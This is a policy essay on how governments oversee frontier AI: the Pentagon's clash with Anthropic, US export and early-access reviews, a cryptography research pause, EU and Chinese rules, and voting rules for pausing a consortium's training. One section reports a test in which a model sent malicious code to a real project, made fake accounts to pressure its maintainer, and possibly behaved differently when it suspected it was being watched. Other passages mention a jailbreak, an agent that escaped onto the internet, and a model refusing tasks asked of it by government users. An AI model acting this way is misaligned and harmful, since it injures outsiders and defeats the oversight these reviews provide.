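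The moratorium had flaws that a pause in AI training might share. The United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before it began, because the laboratories knew the date. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union secretly prepared a large series of tests, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and set off the largest bomb in history two months later. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test. Still, the experience helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. American scientists also used the pause for very small experiments on whether warheads could go off by accident, the kind of safety work an AI pause would be meant to allow.

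President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option open. But germs are slow and unpredictable, the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers worried that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which included the Sverdlovsk laboratory.

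American security survived the Soviet cheating because the United States didn't depend on the weapon it had given up. The test moratorium was similarly tolerable because both superpowers kept the bombs they had, and a rival that tested in secret could only improve on them. These cases show that states will hold back when losing the race is bearable, as the worked example predicts. Superintelligence, however, might be decisive by itself, and a country that gave it up would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

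### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out how it would adopt AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment or explain how he compared the two risks.

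Much of the memo turns this judgment into procedure. Hegseth says the department should be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying AI. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, along with contracting and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war.

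The strategy starts with seven projects, including swarms of AI-enabled weapons, agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes, and access to leading models for three million staff. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI. The department will also measure the systems' use and their contribution to missions, and will base most future funding decisions on those figures. The unclassified text includes no comparable requirement to measure accidents or near misses. This is a direct case of the readiness problem, because a project leader who spends two months on extra tests will look worse in the monthly reports.

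The memo is about using models that companies have already built, and a faulty model in a supply office is much less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence. It also predates the Hugging Face break-in, after which officials may have become more cautious. The laws of war and other statutes still apply. Even so, the memo is the best public evidence of how the department weighs delay against alignment, and its 30-day target leaves little time to check each model.

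### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo also orders the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contracts didn't allow all lawful uses. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In later talks Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

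Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

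The department's main argument is that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised such concerns. The department's spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that commanders face uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

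Anthropic argues that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepts that such weapons may prove vital one day, but says that using today's models in them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also says the department turned down an offer of joint research to improve the models. On surveillance, he argues that the law hasn't caught up with AI, which can combine movement and browsing records that the government may legally buy without a warrant. Anthropic also maintains that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

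If Parnell is right about what the military wants, the weapons limit would have restricted it little. The dispute was mainly over who decides when a model is reliable enough. A developer knows more about how its model fails, while officers know more about the operation and answer to an elected president. Both have an interest in the decision, so neither is an outside examiner.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Judge Rita Lin noted that the official justification was a single four-page memo, and that the government had retreated from its claim about backdoor access. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after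 the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close". Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a separate exclusion under a different law on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas warned that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. That danger can exist even if Lin is right about remote access, because a model can refuse a task without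 anyone at Anthropic intervening. But one of the known refusals came from the ordinary commercial version, used by a health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

| Government action | Latest ruling | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law | Upheld in September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |
| Designation under an older procurement law | Struck down in August | A possible government appeal |
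| Order to contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Blocked in August | A possible government appeal |
| President's ban across federal agencies | Blocked in August | A possible government appeal |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The military isn't waiting for the court, and in September the Defense Department was reportedly close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

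The dispute makes caution more expensive for every AI company that sells to the government. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and its competitors can see what happened to a supplier that insisted on a limit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. If the department controlled a frontier developer directly, the developer's staff would have even less power to refuse.

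The episode also shows that the department will sometimes give up speed to keep control. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", yet he chose to spend months replacing it. A military that cares this much about control has a strong reason to fund alignment work, since a disobedient superintelligence would be a grave threat to that control. But officials may test mainly for obedience to lawful orders, which a misaligned model could fake, and treat every refusal as a defect.

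### What is known about China

China's official documents also describe a military race. Its 2019 defence white paper says warfare is becoming "intelligent", and Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that the armed forces should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. A 2017 national AI plan calls for civilian and military developers to share their advances.

Chinese diplomats sound more cautious. In a position paper submitted to United Nations weapons talks in December 2021, China said that countries should keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage through AI. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has also supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed in 2018 would cover hardly any real weapons. Among other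 conditions, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off and able to teach itself new behaviour.

China has no public counterpart to the Anthropic case. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company that objected would be unlikely to sue the defence ministry or publish its emails. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Chinese officers share Hegseth's view of imperfect alignment. American planners have to guess, as the Manhattan Project's leaders did about Germany. If they overestimate China's haste, they will reject delays they had time for.

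## How have governments used their power over frontier AI?

Several governments have already decided what companies may do with their frontier models. Such decisions can improve safety by making an accident or an attack less likely. They can also speed up the development or use of AI, or give officials more control over who has it. Officials have good reason to describe control as safety, so it helps to look at what they did as well as how they justified it.

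### The American order on early access

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, safer critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

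*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, a central role in the process. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers get it.

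All of this is voluntary on paper, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. According to an analysis on Just Security, Trump couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system by order anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Early access should make cyberattacks less damaging. It does little about misalignment, because the threshold depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A badly misaligned model with modest hacking skills would fall below it. Like other release delays, the 30 days don't slow training.

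### Eighteen days without two models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which led the company to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

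According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got past the model's safeguards. The official added that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had declined. Members of Congress later questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls. S&P Global reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

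Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. The department often sends such letters to firms that sell chips to China. A second analysis on Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. In the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful, because export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology, and Commerce has said that merely being able to obtain it in future doesn't count as a release.

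A jailbreak of a model with Mythos's hacking skills is a safety problem, but a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep the model from foreign adversaries. The government gained some control from Anthropic's promise to submit future models for federal testing. It is harder to tell how much the order improved safety, because the government kept its evaluation secret.

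Some critics think the order was really revenge for Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model, and calls the order an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after the fact. The timing makes this suspicion reasonable. But two weeks later the administration also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon instead of fighting it. Officials were therefore probably worried about hacking too.

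Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic would lose some freedom under such a law but would know in advance which safeguards it needed.

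### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, Sam Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one.

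The government never ordered OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI could hardly ignore that Anthropic had reportedly refused a similar request and then received a compulsory order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now in effect licenses frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is liberal and often criticises Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

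The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) points out in another Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether participating companies can share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

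Officials have a case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. They could still publish how long a review lasts, what a developer must show and how it can appeal. Publishing these rules would also strengthen companies' safety incentives. A developer that knows the standard can invest in meeting it before the review starts, while one that doesn't may gain more from staying on good terms with the White House. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

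Conner wants the government to keep this power. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and proposes that Congress let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure rules, court review and possibly a congressional override. These conditions would make it harder to use a safety review to reward friends, though they might also slow an urgent decision.

RANE makes the opposite complaint, that these restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. Delays of 12 and 18 days can reduce a company's sales but are much less likely to make it lose the lead.

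The government seems to use its review system more often than these two cases suggest. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones. He does not say which models or why. If some of these decisions kept dangerous systems from the public, the government has been more careful than its critics realise, but other developers can't learn from these decisions if they don't hear about them.

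### The pause in code-breaking research

The NSA has also slowed research. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and military secrets. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

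News of the request broke in December 2026, but the pauses had started earlier. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, relies on two anonymous sources. It reports that Anthropic had been holding back since October, that Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. A day before the story, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

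Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

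The statement doesn't mention a pause or a request for one. It also leaves out which algorithms are weak and exactly how and when the researchers found the flaws. These omissions don't contradict the press reports, especially as the companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That suggests they had doubts about a long pause, even if they had agreed to a short one. Altman was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, when he said the government should decide who sees such work and when.

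This is the best evidence so far that the US government will slow frontier research as well as releases. If Reuters' sources are right, it also got the three leading companies to stop at about the same time. That gave each company less reason to fear that an American competitor would overtake it in this field, and they didn't have to make a deal with each other that might break antitrust law. The government could arrange a broader pause for alignment work in the same way, but the companies would have to give up far more, because the cryptography pause left them free to keep training better models.

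The NSA has mixed motives, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It is now considering a requirement that companies show it any significant code-breaking discovery first. That would help it warn people whose systems were at risk, but it could also exploit a weakness before telling anyone. In this case it advised organisations on 2 December to move to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. The agency may lose some intelligence if foreign governments follow the same advice, so the warning is good evidence that it put safety first on this occasion.

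Other proposals would give the government more control. Researchers at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and commercial users might lose some of their ability to search for weaknesses. According to Reuters, a clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. The rule could make theft harder, but it would also keep out most foreign and university researchers, who have found many of the flaws in past encryption systems. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them.

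### A British test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. It doesn't sell AI, so it gains nothing from a quick release and should be a more impartial judge than a developer. In July 2026, however, it lost control of one of its tests.

While the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It published an account of the incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October, about three months later.

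Its researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, which counts against the explanation that it thought the project was only part of the test. When the researchers asked the model separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful, so it apparently understood the harm and went ahead anyway. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well because they suspected they were being watched.

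The test produced knowledge that could help make models safer, and the institute published findings that embarrassed both itself and a developer whose cooperation it needs. But its staff, with no customers or investors pressing them to hurry, made much the same mistake as OpenAI's staff had made in the Hugging Face incident that month. Removing commercial pressure evidently doesn't prevent this kind of accident, because anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities has to let it use them somewhere.

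### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing its rules into law. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and in August 2027 for a second group, including AI in products such as medical devices.

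An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. That is a fair reason to wait, but the postponement lets companies use high-risk AI for up to 16 more months without these protections, which lets them move faster but reduces safety somewhat. The same amendment also tightened the rules in one area by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people.

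The high-risk duties apply mostly to particular uses of AI, so postponing them has little effect on anyone training a superintelligence. A separate part of the Act covers developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer of such a model to assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act the Commission can fine developers for breaking them from August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, much more than California is seeking in fines from OpenAI.

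Europe has an unusual reason to be strict, because the leading AI companies are American and Europe would lose fewer jobs and less investment from a delay than the United States would. It also has a reason to be lenient, because those companies could withhold their best models from Europe and leave its businesses with weaker ones.

### China's approval system

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion must first assess its security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, and they also ban discrimination and violations of privacy.

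A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to test a model. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

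China's regulator holds products back. The Chinese company Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to selected users in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after winning approval. By comparison, GPT-5.6 waited 12 days. The regulator can also warn a company, order corrections or suspend a service. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

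These rules give the Communist Party a great deal of control over the AI output that Chinese citizens see, and they protect users from some ordinary harms. They offer much less protection against a misaligned superintelligence, because they don't apply to a developer that keeps its model from the public. A Chinese company could therefore train a very dangerous system for its own use without filing for approval under these rules. A governance framework that Chinese standards officials issued in September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it isn't binding.

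The American system has a similar gap, since both governments intervene mainly around release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that the two systems will become more alike, because a White House that approves models before release could demand political concessions in return. So far, the American reviews described publicly have been about hacking, not speech.

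### What a regulator's record can show

In each of these cases, most of the cost fell on people outside the government.

| Decision | What it delayed | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| American order on two Claude models | Use of finished models, for 18 days | Anthropic and its customers |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A broad release, for 12 days | OpenAI and its customers |
| American request on cryptography | One field of research, for weeks or months | The three companies |
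| European postponement | The government's own rules, for 12 to 16 months | People whom a faulty system might harm |
| Chinese approval system | Public services, until approval | Developers and their users |

The American government has been much less willing to let caution delay its own AI programmes than a company's. In a January memo, five months before the same administration's order against Anthropic, Hegseth told military staff that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

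A regulator's record is more useful as evidence of which dangers officials take seriously, and they would probably bring the same beliefs to a project of their own. American officials have acted against jailbreaks, hacking and theft by China, so a project they ran would probably guard its models well. There is less evidence that they would stop the project to study misalignment, because they have never publicly cited the risk of a developer losing control of a model as a reason for restricting it.

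VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models thoroughly, so it would probably examine a government project. The NSA belongs to the Department of War. If that department ran the project, an NSA director who thought it should stop would have to say so to his own superior, the secretary.

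## Does slow decision-making make a consortium safer?

In a consortium, some of the people who could object to a training run would not work for the government that wanted to go ahead. A Japanese minister could vote against a run she thought too dangerous without having to overrule a superior in Washington. Consortia also tend to decide slowly, but slow procedures can delay stopping a run as much as starting one, so slowness does not necessarily make a consortium more cautious.

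### What changes when several governments decide

Each member of a consortium can bring its own scientists, who may notice a danger that the others missed. But each member might also assume that another had checked the safety documents properly.

Consortium members can judge a model only if they know a lot about it, and each person who learns its secrets could leak them. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team. A similar theft from an AI consortium could eliminate the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

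When one of OpenAI's agents reached the public internet in September 2026, the company could stop the run on its own authority. A board of nine governments might take days to meet, so a consortium would have to let somebody act in an emergency without waiting for the board.

Slow agreement also makes pauses harder to end. If a rival is seven months behind and the consortium needs a three-month pause, the chance of being overtaken is 21% on the earlier assumptions. If the members then argue for six weeks about whether to resume, that chance rises to 32%, which is well above even the public-minded decider's break-even overtaking risk.

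Consortium members may fear one another as well as the AI. If the United States proposed a pause, its partners might suspect that it wanted time to copy the model, and it might see a partner's proposal as a bargaining tactic. A member that expects its partners to cheat will keep a national project in reserve, which brings back some of the race that the consortium was supposed to end.

The wartime alliance over the atomic bomb had both a veto and this kind of distrust. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 with little debate, because it wanted the same thing as the Americans. A year later Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Most of its members had never heard of the agreement. Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

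### A veto can also keep work going

A veto blocks a motion, so its effect on safety depends on the motion. It pauses work if the members must vote to continue, but prevents a pause if they must vote to stop.

Suppose nine members vote after a worrying test result. Each independently favours continuing with a probability of 0.8, and six votes carry a motion. If the project needs the motion to continue, it stops whenever five or fewer members support it:

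P(stop) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The probability is about 8.6%. If stopping the project requires a motion instead, at least six members must want a halt, and the probability falls to about 0.3%. With the same members and opinions, work is 28 times as likely to stop under the first rule.

The table adds other rules, and a second case in which each member is equally likely to vote either way.

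| Rule | Chance of stopping if each member favours continuing with probability 0.8 | Chance of stopping if the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 20% | 50% |
| Six of nine votes needed to stop | 0.3% | 25% |
| Five of nine votes needed either way | 2.0% | 50% |
| Six of nine votes needed to continue | 8.6% | 75% |
| All nine votes needed to continue | 87% | 99.8% |

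When most members want to continue, a consortium would stop less often than a government acting alone, unless its rules require unanimity to continue. Under any other rule, members with doubts can be outvoted, which is useful if their doubts are mostly mistakes but harmful if they have seen something the others missed. A unanimity rule would stop work 87% of the time even when most members saw little danger, and they would soon look for a way around it.

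Real votes would be correlated, because the members would read the same test results and some would follow Washington. Suppose all nine vote as a bloc half the time and independently otherwise. The chance of stopping becomes 14% if six votes are needed to continue, 10% if six are needed to stop, and 53% if all nine are needed to continue. The voting rule matters less as members vote together more often, and if they always did, the consortium would be no more cautious than a single government.

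Votes can also carry different weights. If one member holds more than half the voting weight and a simple majority decides, the other eight can't affect the result, so the figure is 20% again.

How long each permission lasts also matters. If the members had to renew it every month with six votes, and voted independently each time, the project would have a 66% chance of stopping at least once in a year. If it instead took six votes to stop the project, the chance would be about 4%.

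Governments would face the same choice with a technical off switch. Bostrom imagines a mechanism that would let any n of m governments remotely disable critical AI hardware. With nine governments, setting n at 1 would give each of them a veto, as unanimity does. Setting it at 4 would in effect require six votes to continue, and setting it at 6 would require six votes to stop.

### MacAskill's design

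The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) gives an unusually concrete design for a consortium, with a draft treaty. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. Others could join later, including China. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

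MacAskill wants the larger training runs to put the project decisively ahead, so that it can go slowly at crucial points. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. That is worth accepting only if the project uses its lead to slow down, so it matters a lot who can order a pause.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones two-thirds.

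The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including when to deploy a model and which company should build it. Starting or pausing a training run isn't on the list, which implies that a simple majority decides. The United States has a majority by itself, so it could pause or continue training even if every partner objected.

| Decision | Votes needed | What the US could do with 52% |
|---|---|---|
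| Start, pause or resume training | More than half | Decide alone |
| Adopt a scaling policy | Two-thirds | Block, but not decide alone |
| Deploy a model or release its weights | Two-thirds | Block, but not decide alone |
| Enforce the project's agreements | Two-thirds | Block, but not decide alone |

The scaling policy could make the project more cautious than this suggests. The treaty requires AI development to follow such a policy, which the members must adopt by a two-thirds majority. If the policy required training to stop at a certain level of capability until safeguards were ready, stopping would become the default. But somebody would have to judge whether a model had reached that level and whether the safeguards were good enough. Unless the policy specified otherwise, this would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone. The United States could also block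 enforcement against itself.

The two-thirds rule could still let the United States take major decisions alone. Normally it would need nearly every founding ally or some later members, because all nine founders together would hold only 67%. But if companies bought the whole 23%, the voting shares would add up to at most 77% of the equity, and the American 52% would be at least 67.5% of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine, as in the worked example. The treaty text leaves out this safeguard.

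Two technical measures would give the allies more power than their votes do. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If any one leader could use them alone, the project would in effect need every leader's agreement to continue. MacAskill would also like to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree and any four could block it. If each new training run needed fresh permission to decrypt, this would amount to the 8.6% rule.

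MacAskill intends both measures to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI, not to settle arguments about safety. A leader who shut down the data centres over a disputed test result might break up the alliance, so a leader with doubts but no proof would probably not use the kill switch. MacAskill also thinks the United States might well refuse shared kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

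A simpler remedy would be to classify training beyond an agreed level of capability as a major decision. With the founders' vote included, any four of the nine could then keep the project paused. But MacAskill gave the United States control of ordinary decisions to persuade it to join, and this change would take away its control of one of the most important.

### Intelsat and its rivals

MacAskill based his design on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, whose rules on deadlock favoured going ahead. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of allies with another 12.5%. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, that threshold fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together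 held exactly 8.5%. The European members could delay a launch for two months, but they couldn't prevent it if those three sided with the Americans. A consortium worried about superintelligence would want work to stay stopped until its members agreed.

Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, and they moved quickly. They signed their first agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law behind the project, launched a satellite the following April, and had global coverage by 1969. COMSAT, the company that managed the system and represented the United States, had ordered the first satellite before the other members signed. A consortium can evidently move fast when its dominant member is in a hurry and the others have no better option.

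Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Forethought notes that a Soviet rival, Intersputnik, appeared in 1971 but stayed small. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier to set up regional systems. Most of the later competition came from domestic and regional systems, including European ones, and from fibre-optic cables. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

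A consortium building superintelligence might need to stay together for only a few years, but its members would have far more to gain by leaving than Intelsat's members did. Intelsat provides little evidence about how cautious such a consortium would be, because a communications satellite can't cause a global catastrophe and Intelsat's members never had to decide whether to stop for fear of one.

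### CERN and the end of the world

Before CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN published safety studies in 2003 and 2008. Five physicists, mostly CERN theorists, wrote the second study, and none of them were part of the collider's experiments.

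The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. They estimated that these collisions already amounted to about 100,000 of the collider's complete research programmes, and the Earth was still here. One objection was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap even the fast ones, and that these stars have survived. A committee of scientists from outside CERN reviewed and endorsed the report.

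CERN handled the danger more openly than the Manhattan Project, since anyone could check its reasoning before the collider started. But joint ownership may not be the reason, because Brookhaven, an American national laboratory, had published a similar study in 1999 before starting a smaller collider. CERN's voting rules also had little effect on the outcome, because none of its member governments was seriously trying to stop the project.

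Nine days after the collider's first beam, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged 53 magnets. CERN spent 14 months on repairs, then ran the collider at about half its intended energy until it rebuilt the connections in 2013 and 2014. Fermilab, near Chicago, was also looking for the Higgs boson, so the delay could have let Fermilab find it first. Coming second would have been disappointing, but no member government would have seen it as a threat to its security.

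### ITER's long delay

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. A schedule presented in 2024 put the start of research in 2034 and added about €5 billion to the cost.

Much of ITER's delay came from sharing the work among its members, not from caution. The members contribute mostly components instead of cash, so that each learns how to make them. Dividing the work this way also made the parts harder to fit together. Europe and South Korea, for example, divided the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vacuum vessel between them, and the edges of the first Korean sectors did not match the design closely enough for straightforward welding.

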